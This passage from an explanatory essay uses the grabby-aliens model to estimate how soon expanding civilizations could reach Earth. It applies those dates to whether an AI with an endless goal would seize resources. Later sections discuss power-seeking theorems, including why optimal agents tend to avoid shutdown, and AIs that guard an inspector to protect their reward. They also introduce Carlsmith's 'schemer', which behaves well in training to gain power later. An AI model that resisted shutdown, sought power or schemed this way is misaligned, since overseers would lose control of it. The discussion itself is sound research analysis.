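1 − (1 − *h*)^(1/*v*³ − 1)

With *h* set to 40%, the formula gives these results.

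| Expansion speed | Chance of seeing at least one expander |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 97% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 2% |

An empty sky would be very unlikely if expanders moved at half the speed of light, and almost certain if they moved at 99% of it. By Bayes' rule, our empty sky favors the faster speed over the slower by a factor of about 35. It provides almost no evidence about whether fast expanders exist.

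Moore (2022), in a review also titled *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, uses a diagram to explain the same effect. Slower expansion shrinks the region from which aliens would already have reached us, leaving a larger region in which we could see them coming.

Hanson and colleagues use the effect to estimate *s*. They find that speeds below about a third of light speed fit our empty sky very poorly, and they conclude that expanders travel at more than half of light speed. This assumes that we would recognize alien territory if we saw it. If it looks only subtly different from the rest of space, we can't infer the expanders' speed from the sky, and astronomers might one day find the faint circular borders of their territories.

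### The time until a meeting

For two combinations of speed and power, the paper states exactly how long it would take a newly expanding civilization's frontier to touch another's.

| Case | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of light speed, *n* = 6 | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters of light speed, *n* = 12 | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

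In the six-step case, the meeting has a 1% chance of happening within 19 million years and a 25% chance of happening within 488 million. The paper's abstract gives the range as roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and the press release gives roughly a billion. *How Far To Grabby Aliens?*, an earlier post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gave a median of about half a billion.

Meetings come sooner in the twelve-step case almost entirely because *n* is higher. A higher *n* makes civilizations appear closer together in time, so each has less time to spread before it meets a neighbor. The civilizations also move faster in that case, but this has little effect on when they meet. The model has to match today's date whatever the speed, so halving the speed also halves the typical distance between civilizations, and the frontiers take just as long to meet.

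The figures include civilizations that can see another one from the start, but we see none. In the six-step case, at least three-quarters of civilizations can see a neighbor when they begin, so that case fits our observations badly. In the twelve-step case, at least a quarter can, and another quarter must wait 425 million years or more to see one. A neighbor we can't yet see is probably farther away, or began later, than one we could see, so our wait is probably somewhat longer than the table shows.

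### The yearly chance of a meeting

For an AI weighing risks, a yearly chance is more convenient than a set of percentiles. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate *λ* is constant, the chance that the event has happened by time *t* is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

Each percentile in the table gives a value of *λ* when put into this formula. Hanson and colleagues do not publish such a rate, so the following figures are calculated from their table.

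| Case | *λ* from the 1st percentile | *λ* from the 25th | *λ* from the 75th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of light speed, *n* = 6 | 5.3 in 10 billion | 5.9 in 10 billion | 6.2 in 10 billion |
| Three-quarters of light speed, *n* = 12 | 16.8 in 10 billion | 15.3 in 10 billion | 15.7 in 10 billion |

The three estimates in each row are close, although they come from times that differ by a factor of more than 100. A constant hazard rate of about 6 in 10 billion per year therefore fits the six-step case well, and about 16 in 10 billion fits the twelve-step case. At the lower rate, the chance of a meeting in any one century is about 6 in 100 million.

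The fit describes an observer's uncertainty. The frontier we would meet first may already be on its way, in which case its arrival date is settled and we don't know it. The three percentiles also don't constrain the rate after the 75th, so the formula is less reliable beyond a few billion years.

### Meeting is not arrival

All of these dates are for cases in which both civilizations expand. Two frontiers that approach each other at the same speed meet halfway. If an AI stays on Earth, the aliens have to cross the other half too, so they arrive later than the meeting date. The alien argument is about an AI that does not expand, so the relevant date is the arrival date.

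Hanson and colleagues calculate when another civilization's frontier would reach a given starting point if nothing stopped it, and they place the meeting midway in time between the start and that arrival. The delay until arrival is therefore twice the delay until the meeting, but only on the simulation's clock.

This clock, called model time, accounts for the expansion of the universe. A frontier covers the same distance on a map of the galaxies in every unit of model time, even though the real distances between galaxies keep growing. The frontier can keep up this speed because the civilization stops at each galaxy, builds new ships there and sends them onward. In the paper's simplified history of the universe, the age of the universe grows as the cube of model time.

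For example, at the 25th percentile of the six-step case, the meeting happens when the universe is about 14.3 billion years old, compared with 13.8 billion today. Model time will have grown by about 1.17% by then. Arrival requires twice that growth, or about 2.33%. Since 1.0233³ is about 1.072, the universe will be about 7.2% older at arrival than it is now, so arrival is about 1 billion years away.

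The same calculation for the other percentiles gives the following arrival dates for an agent that stays at home.

| Case | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of light speed, *n* = 6 | 38 million years | 1 billion years | 4.7 billion years | About 3 in 10 billion |
| Three-quarters of light speed, *n* = 12 | 12 million years | 380 million years | 1.8 billion years | About 8 in 10 billion |

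Staying at home roughly halves the hazard rate. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens arriving millions of years from now, which would be unusually early in this model. The chance of an arrival within the next 10 million years is about 0.3% in the six-step case and 0.8% in the twelve-step case.

The expansion of space limits how far any journey starting now can reach. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts this limit at about 16.7 billion light-years, and a frontier moving at half the speed of light would get only half as far. These limits offer an AI on Earth little protection if its nearest expanding neighbor is about 800 million light-years away.

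All these dates depend on the model being right. In the second part of *How Far To Grabby Aliens?*, Hanson lists the assumptions behind his estimate, including that Earth is not already inside alien territory and that we can roughly estimate the expansion speed and the number of hard steps. Other researchers have disputed some of the assumptions.

The dates also take it for granted that expanding civilizations exist, and earlier estimates left a substantial chance that nobody else is out there at all. If someone has a credence *q* that the model's civilizations exist, her chance of an arrival by time *t* is

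*q* × (1 − e^(−*λt*))

The value of *q* can't be derived from the model. If *q* is 50%, every chance in the model is halved, and the total never rises above 50%, however long she waits.

### How much warning the light would give

An AI that stayed at home would normally see an expanding civilization before it arrived. How long before depends on the speed. Suppose that the civilization starts at a distance *d*, in light-years, and moves at a fraction *v* of the speed of light. The first light from its expansion takes *d* years to arrive and the frontier takes *d*/*v* years, so the warning lasts

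*d* × (1/*v* − 1)

Olson points out that when the first light arrives, the frontier has already covered a fraction *v* of the distance. The AI would see a civilization just starting to spread, though its frontier would already be much closer. For a civilization that starts 800 million light-years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe during the journey, the warning would be as follows.

| Expansion speed | Distance already covered when the first light arrives | Warning |
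|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 50% | 800 million years |
| 75% | 75% | 267 million years |
| 90% | 90% | 89 million years |
| 99% | 99% | 8 million years |

The actual warning would be shorter, since a civilization's first few galaxies might not look different right away. Olson's 2018 paper includes a delay between settlers reaching a galaxy and any change visible from outside it, and treats 100 million years as extremely long. But at 99% of light speed, even a 10-million-year delay would eliminate the warning, and the aliens would arrive before the first sign of their engineering.

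Aaronson has this situation in mind when he says that it is too late once we can see the aliens. He thinks a search could succeed only in the tiny window between their first light reaching us and their arrival. If they expanded at half the speed of light, however, that window could last hundreds of millions of years.

A shorter warning also leaves less space for anyone who starts to expand only after seeing the aliens. By then the aliens' frontier has covered a fraction *v* of the distance, and the two sides split what remains. The late starter can advance toward the aliens by only (1 − *v*)/2 of the original distance, which is 25% at half of light speed and 0.5% at 99%. It would have more room in other directions. Olson finds that a higher speed limit for both sides helps the late starter only up to a point. Beyond that point, the late starter loses more space to the aliens' head start than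 it gains from its own extra speed.

### Quiet civilizations for each expanding one

The model assumes that expanding civilizations grow out of quiet ones, with *R* quiet civilizations for each one that expands, so a civilization like ours would have a 1/*R* chance of giving rise to an expander. Hanson and colleagues calculated how large *R* must be before we should expect even one quiet civilization in various places. Their results for six hard steps are below, and the last two rows assume that quiet civilizations last a million years.

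| Where we expect one quiet civilization | *R* needed if expanders move at light speed | *R* needed at half of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| In our galaxy at any time so far | More than 10,000 | More than 1,250 |
| Anywhere, with its signals reaching us now | More than 1,000 | More than 250 |
| In our galaxy and active now | More than 10 million | More than 2.5 million |

If quiet civilizations last only 100,000 years, the values of *R* in the last two rows are ten times higher. Neighbors in our galaxy are therefore likely only if very few civilizations ever expand, which would make humanity's own chance of expanding very small too. In a Twitter poll by one of the authors, the median estimate of *R* was about 2.5, which would mean we almost certainly have no neighbors in our galaxy. The paper itself does not estimate *R*, as Hanson stressed in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, his reply to a critic.

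Olson gives a reason why *R* might be low. Even if most alien species did not want to expand, some might build a superintelligent AI without enough care, and that AI might seek resources for its own purposes. An AI that took over galaxies to protect a red car would itself be an expanding civilization under the model's definition, whatever had happened to its builders.

But a low *R* would not bring the first frontier to Earth any sooner. The model estimates the birth rate of expanding civilizations from today's date, not from *R*, so a lower *R* only means fewer quiet civilizations. If *R* is below about 1,000, there has probably never been another civilization in our galaxy, and any aliens who threatened the car would have to come from another galaxy.

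## How the dates change with the assumptions

Hanson and colleagues estimated their dates by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which expanding civilizations begin, by counting hard steps in Earth's history, and by inferring how fast civilizations expand from the fact that we see none. Other researchers have challenged all three. Some of the challenges would move the estimated arrival back by billions of years, and others make it doubtful that any aliens will arrive.

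### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Suppose she considers two theories equally likely: either 10 civilizations ever appear, or 1,000 do. She then learns that hers was the seventh to appear. The chance that a random civilization is the seventh is 1 in 10 on the first theory and 1 in 1,000 on the second, so she should now favor the first by 100 to 1.

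Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer reasons as if she were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. Before she knows her place among them, she therefore gives more credence to theories with more observers. In the same example, her existence alone favors the theory with 1,000 civilizations by 100 to 1. Learning that hers was the seventh moves the odds back by the same factor, to even, because each theory contains exactly one seventh civilization.

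Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA, with civilizations that have not yet expanded as the reference class. Olson also used SSA until the philosopher Toby Ord asked him how SIA would change his conclusions. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), Olson applies SIA, starting with equal credence in every order of magnitude of the rate at which expanders appear. He then weighs two effects of a higher rate. It makes a civilization like ours more likely to appear, because every expander presumably went through a stage like ours, but it also leaves less unclaimed space, the only place where we could have appeared.

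Most details of cosmic history cancel out of the result. If expanders move at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is

1 − *v*³

Olson also calculates the share of the universe that expanders will never reach if a search of the whole sky has found none. In his model of planet formation, the average number of frontiers that would eventually reach a typical place is about 164 times the number that would have reached it by now, so this share is about 1 / (1 + 164*v*³).

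| Expansion speed | Chance that at least one expander is visible | Share of the universe never reached, if a full search finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 99.9% | 86% |
| 50% | 88% | 5% |
| 80% | 49% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 27% | 0.8% |

For an AI that stays on Earth, the last column is roughly the chance that aliens never arrive. If they travel at half the speed of light or more, some will almost certainly arrive.

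Olson distrusts the strength of this result. Someone could begin with credence spread over 10¹²² orders of magnitude, and SIA would still narrow it to about three. He compares this to the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, in which a philosopher keeps betting on the theory with more observers despite mounting experimental evidence against it. He considers SIA the weakest part of his argument. But his earlier SSA estimates also had a weakness, because they required forecasting where life could arise in the very distant future, including whether it can arise around small, long-lived stars.

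The SSA result depends on the answer to that question. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the research nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook tested both assumptions in an extended version of Hanson's model. He varied eight quantities, including the number of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and the share of civilizations that expand. He then updated on our date, on the fact that Earth has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and has about 1 billion left, and on the fact that we see no expanders.

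Under SIA, the credence that we are alone in the observable universe was 0.2% or less. Under SSA, it was between 64% and 95%, depending on the starting credences and which observers he counted. His middle case, which used Hanson's reference class, gave 85%.

The SSA figure contradicts Hanson's team, although they used the same assumption and reference class. Both sides agree that SSA favors theories on which our early date is typical. One such theory is Hanson's deadline, and another is that planets around long-lived stars never produce advanced life. Cook's calculation mostly favors the second. In one test he started with only a 0.3% credence that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. The update raised it to 55%, and the credence that we are alone was still about 58%. Under SSA, only someone already certain that long-lived stars can host advanced life should conclude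 that expanders are probably on their way.

He also thinks that Hanson's team changed reference class partway through. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but then compared humanity with all advanced life. Our earliness is puzzling only if there are both many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets, and in the wider group our date is evidence against that combination.

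The choice between SSA and SIA changes the probability of an arrival much more than its date. The Center on Long-Term Risk page describes a simulated world that fits the evidence best under either assumption. It has five hard steps and about 7,000 expanders in each volume the size of the observable universe, moving at 80% of light speed. The chance that light from an expander reaches Earth in the next century is about 1 in 20 million, or 5 in 10 billion per year. The median wait for that light is 1.5 billion years, and the frontier would arrive later. Hanson's model gives similar figures.

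SIA also lowers the chance that a civilization like ours will go on to expand. Olson and Ord published this result in 2021, and Cook's model reproduces it. Observers like us are most numerous if many civilizations reach our stage and few of them spread. Under SIA, someone who started out thinking that a 1% chance of expanding and a 100% chance were equally likely should now think 1% a hundred times as likely as 100%. A lower chance of expanding means a higher *R*, the number of quiet civilizations for each expander, but it doesn't change the arrival date.

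A third approach uses wagers instead of probabilities. An agent asks which policy would do best if every copy of it, in every possible world, followed that policy. Lukas Finnveden concluded in 2019 that someone who reasons this way and wants the greatest total welfare should act as if there are expanders in our future. Cook reached the same conclusion, partly because such a person gives extra weight to worlds where many copies of her exist and where each could control a great deal. In one such world, with only about 150 expanders per observable universe, the median wait for their first light is 20 billion years. An AI that cared about one car would not value more territory for its own sake, so it would not share the reason for favoring worlds where each copy could control a great deal.

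### If evolution had few hard steps or none

The dates are more sensitive to *n*, the number of hard steps. In 2025, Mills and colleagues reassessed the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. They proposed an alternative in which none of these needs to be a hard step, and humans appeared when they did because global conditions on Earth became suitable in stages. If so, the intervals in Earth's history reflect changes in the environment, and we cannot use them to infer how many unlikely events human evolution required.

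In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual lists of hard steps leave out the two transitions that matter most, the genetic code and symbolic language. They reason that a code is useless without an interpreter, which the code itself helps to specify. The genetic code, for instance, contains the instructions for the molecules that read it. Evolution therefore has to establish both together and keep them stable despite noise, and only a narrow set of paths does so. The paper presents this as a conjecture, supported by a game-theoretic analysis. It gives a reason why some steps might be difficult, but a difficult step isn't necessarily hard in Carter's sense.

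If these two transitions were the only hard steps, *n* would be 2 instead of 6. The effect on the dates follows from the model. The yearly number of births grows as the age of the universe to the power *n* − 1. In the simplified cosmic history that Hanson's team uses, the volume from which frontiers could have reached any given place grows in proportion to that age. The number of frontiers that would have reached a typical place therefore grows as the age to the power *n* + 1. If expanders hold 40% of the universe today, the chance that one reaches a place that is still free by the time the universe is *t* billion years old is

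1 − 0.6^((*t*/13.8)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

This gives the following dates for an AI that stays at home.

| Hard steps | Chance of arrival per year, now | Time until an arrival is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.8 in 10 billion | 0.9 billion years |
| 6 | 2.6 in 10 billion | 1.8 billion years |
| 3 | 1.5 in 10 billion | 3.3 billion years |
| 2 | 1.1 in 10 billion | 4.6 billion years |
| 1 (constant birth rate) | 0.7 in 10 billion | 7.4 billion years |

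The rates for six and twelve steps are lower than the 3 and 8 in 10 billion calculated earlier from the simulations, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than any single row. The last row also assumes that civilizations could appear from the beginning of the universe. If they could appear only later, the same 40% would have built up in less time, and the present rate of arrivals would be higher.

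Fewer hard steps would also remove much of the reason to think that expanders exist, let alone that they hold 40% of the universe's volume. On Hanson and colleagues' figures, if *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years, humanity may not have appeared early enough for its date to be evidence of expanders.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) shows how wide the uncertainty then becomes. David Kipping, the astronomer who co-wrote the beaker argument with Lewis, drops hard steps. In his model, each galaxy has the same constant chance per year of launching a wave of self-copying machines, beginning when the universe was 4.5 billion years old. Every galaxy that a wave reaches stops producing observers like us. If the waves travel at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full by now even if only about one galaxy in a million had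 ever launched one. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

The filled share changes sharply with the birth rate. If one birth rate fills half the universe, a rate ten times higher fills 99.9% of it, and a much lower rate leaves it almost empty. In Kipping's simplest expanding universe, a birth rate 100 times lower makes the half-filling time ten times longer. That figure leaves out the accelerating expansion of the universe, which slows late expanders further.

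Unless some argument fixes the birth rate, it is unlikely to fall in the narrow band where the universe is about half full. SIA provides such an argument. Kipping finds that it most favors the birth rate at which waves have filled 63% of the universe, because civilizations are then common but still have room to appear. Under SSA, our existence in an unclaimed region is only weak evidence about the birth rate unless one also asks why we appeared at this date. Someone who rejects both SIA and the hard-steps argument has no good reason to expect an arrival within a few billion years.

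### If expanders are hard to see

Hanson's estimate of the speed assumes that we could recognize alien territory. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev argues that we might not. He thinks that once a civilization has AI-run industry beyond its home planet, it would need few resources to send small machines to other stars as backups and archives. His example is a 10-kilogram probe that moves at 1% of the speed of light, takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours to launch and could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. The machines would use a small share of local materials, spend long periods dormant, avoid living planets and limit their own copying.

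If expansion looks like this, the empty sky is no evidence against slow frontiers. How much a slower speed would delay an arrival depends on how we estimate the birth rate. The delay is small in Hanson's model, which has to match today's date, but large if the birth rate is fixed. In that case, Kipping's formulas imply that a frontier ten times slower takes about 32 times as long to fill half of an expanding universe without dark energy, and about 6 times as long in a universe that doesn't expand.

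More fundamentally, quiet expansion would remove the basis for the arrival dates in Hanson's model. Ivliev says that the model's estimates of hard steps and of the share of civilizations that expand would still limit how common quiet expanders are. But the model explains our early date by the deadline that expanders impose on new civilizations, and machines that deliberately spare living planets would impose none. We could then infer nothing from our date about how many of them there are.

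Quiet machines may even have reached the solar system long ago without anyone noticing. Ivliev prefers the simpler explanation that we have found no artifacts because no civilization old and capable enough arose close enough to reach us. The alternatives require every such civilization to hold back, spread very thinly, or leave only traces too faint for us to detect. He concedes that searches for artifacts are underdeveloped, so finding none is weak evidence. His hypothesis is also speculative at every step, since nobody has built the industry it describes.

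### How far away a threat can start

The accelerating expansion of space limits how far any journey can reach. The Center on Long-Term Risk page takes this limit from Ord's 2021 paper *The Edges of Our Universe*. Anything leaving Earth now can affect only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. The same limit applies to journeys toward Earth, so a civilization that starts today outside that region can never get here, even at the speed of light. At half of light speed, the reachable share falls to about 0.6%, because volume shrinks with the cube of the distance. Civilizations that started earlier could come from farther away.

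The accelerating expansion of the universe eventually ends the threat from outside our own group of galaxies. In Cook's model, once the universe is about 150 billion years old, civilizations can spread only within structures that gravity holds together, such as the Milky Way, whatever their speed. An AI that had kept its car red until then would have to fear only neighbors inside the same structure, so even an AI whose goal has no end date does not face an endless stream of possible invaders from elsewhere.

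These limits matter mainly if expanders are rare. If a single expander began today at a random place in the observable universe, the chance that it could ever reach Earth would be at most 4.5%.

These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Astronomers are still testing this. If dark energy weakened, civilizations from farther away could arrive, and the isolation would begin later or perhaps never. If it strengthened, fewer could arrive. Neither change would have much effect on arrivals from nearby galaxies over the next billion years.

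### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | What happens to the arrival date if it changes | How contested it is |
|---|---|---|
| We should reason by SSA | With SIA, the date stays about the same but expanders almost certainly exist | Heavily, and for decades |
| Long-lived stars can host advanced life | If they can't, SSA makes it likely that nobody comes | Open, with little direct evidence |
| Evolution had about six hard steps | With two, the typical arrival moves from about 2 to about 5 billion years away, and the case for expanders weakens | Strongly, since 2025 |
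| We could see alien territory | If not, slow frontiers become possible, and an arrival could be much later or already past | The alternative is speculative |
| Expanders prevent new civilizations from arising | If they don't, today's date can't be used to estimate when they arrive | Disputed by supporters of quiet expansion |
| Dark energy is constant | If it weakens, more distant civilizations can eventually arrive | Standard, but under test |

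### An estimate that allows for nobody coming

An AI still has to multiply the model's chances of an arrival by *q*, its credence that expanding civilizations exist. Suppose it cannot decide between SSA and SIA and gives each a weight of one half. Cook's middle case gives a 15% chance that we are not alone under SSA, and under SIA the chance is almost 100%. The average is

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.575

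or about 58%. This value of *q* is somewhat too high, since some expanders in the observable universe could never reach Earth.

The six-step case gives an arrival rate of about 3 in 10 billion per year for an AI that stays at home. Over a billion years, the chance of an arrival if expanders exist is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. Multiplying by the 58% chance that expanders exist gives an overall chance of 15%. The same calculation gives the following chances for other periods.

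| Period from now | If expanders certainly exist | With the even split (58%) | Under SSA alone (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 3 in 100 million | 1.7 in 100 million | 0.5 in 100 million |
| 1 million years | 0.03% | 0.017% | 0.005% |
| 100 million years | 3% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 1 billion years | 26% | 15% | 4% |
| No end date | Up to 100% | Up to 58% | Up to 15% |

With two hard steps instead of six, the figures for the first 100 million years would be a little under half as large. The table leaves out aliens who are already here and hiding, and any quiet civilization in our own galaxy that might set out later.

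The chance is about seven times as high in the left-hand column as in the right-hand one, and almost nine million times as high for a billion years as for a century.

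## Goals with an end date and goals without one

The arrival of aliens is almost impossible within a century but quite possible within a billion years. The threat they pose to an AI's goal, such as keeping its car red, therefore depends mostly on how long the AI wants the goal to hold.

An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future its goals extend, which can differ from the time it spends on them. A woman who plants an oak for her great-grandchildren to climb has a horizon of about a century, even though planting it takes her ten minutes.

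### Goal horizon, planning ability and task length

How far into the future an AI's goals reach is different from how long a task it can complete, though the two are easy to confuse. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents built on language models, also uses "long-horizon" to describe tasks, specifically those that take many decisions or actions in sequence. According to the survey, the same model completes longer tasks when developers improve its harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. A new harness can therefore lengthen the tasks a model completes without changing its goals.

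An agent's planning ability is how far ahead it can work out the consequences of its actions. A chess program may look dozens of moves ahead, but its goal does not extend past the end of the game.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that are closer to goal horizon. It defines "time horizon" as the future moment at which an agent's results count, and "temporal preference" as how much the value of an outcome depends on when it happens. The two can vary separately. An agent might care about every year from now to the end of time, but about each year a little less than the one before.

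An AI would gather resources to prepare for distant aliens only if it had a goal that extends far into the future and the ability to act on it. It could have one without the other. An AI that can manage only a day's work might want a car kept red forever, though it could do little about it, while an AI that could run a project for centuries might have no goals beyond this afternoon.

### The chance of an arrival before the goal ends

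The chances below assume that expanding civilizations exist, and use the hazard rate of about 3 in 10 billion per year from the six-step case of Hanson's model.

| Goal horizon | Example | Chance that aliens arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | The car is red until Friday | 4 in a trillion |
| 20 years | The car is red for as long as it is likely to run | 6 in a billion |
| 100 years | The car is red while anyone who has seen it is alive | 3 in 100 million |
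| 1 million years | The car outlasts most species | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100 million years | The car outlasts the present continents' positions | 3% |
| 1 billion years | The car is red for as long as Earth can support complex life | 26% |
| No end | The car is red forever | Nearly 100% |

At this rate, the chance passes one in a million after about 3,300 years, 1% after 34 million years and 50% after 2.3 billion.

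The figures for short horizons are probably too high, because they ignore the fact that we see no expanding civilizations. A civilization expanding at half the speed of light could reach us within the next century without our having seen it yet only if it started less than 100 light-years away. At 99% of light speed, it could have started up to 9,900 light-years away, which is well inside our galaxy. Expanding civilizations in the model are typically hundreds of millions of light-years apart, so the true chance for a century should be far below 3 in 100 million. This correction fails if we could not recognize an expanding civilization, or if its early stages were invisible. It also shrinks with longer horizons, and is much smaller at a billion years.

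### Discounting

Some agents have no end date but care less about later years. Suppose that an AI earns one point for each year the car is red, and that it values a point *t* years from now at e^(−*δt*) points today. Here *δ* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which its concern shrinks. If nothing threatens the car, all the future points together are worth

1/*δ*

If aliens may arrive at a hazard rate *λ*, the chance that the car is still red after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Each point then shrinks for two reasons, and the total becomes

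1/(*δ* + *λ*)

The share of the goal's value that the AI should expect to lose to aliens is the difference between these totals divided by the first one, which simplifies to

*λ* / (*λ* + *δ*)

An agent that discounts at 1% a year behaves as if there were a 1% chance each year that it will stop caring. The share lost in the formula is therefore also the chance that the aliens arrive before the agent stops caring.

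| Discount rate per year | Average time until it stops caring | Share of value lost to aliens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 3 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 3 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 in 10 billion | 3.3 billion years | 50% |
| None | Never | Everything |

A discount rate that people would consider tiny makes aliens nearly irrelevant. At 0.1% a year, an AI would care about the year 3000 more than a third as much as today, but would expect to lose only 3 ten-millionths of its goal's value to aliens. For aliens to threaten even 1% of the value, the rate would have to be below about 3 in 100 million per year.

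Bostrom's remark that discounting does not by itself end expansion is compatible with this, because he compared losses and gains that both lie in the distant future. An AI that gathers resources now to fight aliens in a billion years takes the loss now, so discounting reduces only the value of its gain.

### Five goals that are hard to classify

"Paint the car by Friday" is a goal with a near end date, at least as far as aliens are concerned. The deadline limits which resources could help. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe it as incoherent for an agent to choose actions that can't have any effect by its deadline. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over 4 light-years away, so a round trip would take at least about eight and a half years. An AI with five days to paint a car has no use for other stars. It could still use anything on Earth that would help by Friday, so such a deadline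 does little to protect people nearby.

Adding "and keep it red" to "Paint the car by Friday" removes the goal's end date. People often say only the shorter version but mean something like the longer one, since a car's owner expects the paint to last, perhaps for 20 years. She could ask for the car to be red until a fixed date in 2046, and the chance of aliens interfering would be about 6 in a billion. A fixed date works better than "for as long as the car is on the road", because an AI that earned a point for every year the car was red and on the road would have a reason to keep it on the road forever.

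The instruction "Make sure the car is red" has no stated end. It could apply until the job is finished, for the owner's lifetime, or forever. Suppose the AI gives 99% credence to the first reading and 1% to the last, and maximizes its expected score across both. The chance that aliens spoil the goal is then about 1%, almost all of it from the "forever" reading, which the AI thinks is probably wrong. That is more than 300,000 times the chance for a goal lasting a century. A vague instruction is therefore nearly as exposed to alien interference as an endless one, unless the AI acts only on the most likely meaning or asks the owner which she meant.

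An AI's success at a short-term goal may also be checked much later. Suppose the car must be red at noon on Friday, and an inspector will look at a photograph of it ten years later. Nothing that happens on Saturday can change whether the car was red on Friday, so an AI that cares about the car has a horizon of five days. An AI that cares about the inspector's verdict has a horizon of ten years, and it has a reason to guard the photograph, and perhaps the inspector, for all ten years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, makes a similar distinction between kinds of "reward-seeker". People usually imagine a reward-seeker as an AI that does whatever will earn the most reward at the end of its training episode, the stretch of work that its developers score. Redwood also considers reward-seekers that respond to incentives from distant parties. An AI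 that would work for a reward promised in a million years would have a million-year horizon, however short its task.

According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI can always use more resources to become surer of its success. Checking the car is useful before noon on Friday because the AI can still repaint it. After noon, the AI can only find out what happened. If it is 99% sure of success, it should expect an honest check to make it a little surer in most cases and much less sure in a few, for an average of 99%. Checks after noon therefore can't be expected to raise the probability of success, so an end date removes the motive for certainty as well as the motive for defense.

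The last case is an agent that discounts but cares about its successors, such as the first in a chain of AIs that each run for a century and then build a replacement. Each AI cares about its own century, plus a fraction *b* of however well its replacement does by the replacement's own standards. Since the replacement cares about its successor too, the first AI indirectly cares about all of them, with weights *b*, *b*², *b*³ and so on. If *b* is 0.9, this amounts to discounting at about 0.1% a year, and the first AI should expect to lose about 3 ten-millionths of the value to aliens. If *b* is 1, there is no discounting from one century to the next, and the loss is total, even if every AI discounts heavily within its own century.

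An AI with a short horizon might also build a successor with a long one, because it does not care what happens after its own goal ends. The time limit its designers put on the first AI's goal would then not limit what the successor does.

### What theorems say about discounting and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked out mathematically when an agent's best strategy is to gain power. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with finitely many states, where the agent's actions move it between states and each state gives a reward. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward *k* steps ahead counts *γ*ᵏ times as much as one now. They define power, roughly, as the average score an agent could achieve from a given state if its reward function were drawn at random.

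In the main example, an agent can go left or right. The right side contains a copy of everything on the left, plus additional options. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of each left-hand state and its copy makes right better. So across every possible shuffling of the rewards among states, right is optimal at least as often as left. Going right also gives the agent more power.

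This result holds for every value of *γ*, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. At *γ* = 0 the agent looks only at its next reward, so if rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere, left and right are equally likely to be best.

The results that cover more realistic environments apply at *γ* = 1. The agent then cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so temporary rewards make no difference. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up where there are more long-run possibilities. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. In *Pac-Man*, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble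 the game's normal score.

Turner and colleagues prove less about values of *γ* just below 1. They show that power changes smoothly with *γ*, so an action that gives strictly more power at 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. They leave the link between optimal behavior at 1 and optimal behavior near 1 to future work. Their statement that agents with *γ* near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

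The average reach of a discount factor *γ* depends on the length of a step. If each step is a year, a *γ* of 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1% a year and an average reach of a century. If each step is a second, the average reach is less than two minutes.

An agent at *γ* = 1 that wants a red car is the endless maximizer in the alien argument. If aliens took the car for good in 5 billion years, the agent's long-run average reward would be zero, the same as if they took it tomorrow. The theorems are therefore strongest for the kind of agent that distant aliens threaten most. They don't show what that agent would do, because they concern most reassignments of a reward function and not any particular one. They also apply only to perfect strategies in finite worlds.

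### Goals that outlast a training episode

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, treats how far into the future an AI's goals extend as one of the main differences between a manageable misaligned AI and a dangerous one. His report *Scheming AIs* (2023) compares a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", which wants only a high score in its current training episode, with a "schemer", which behaves well in training to get power later.

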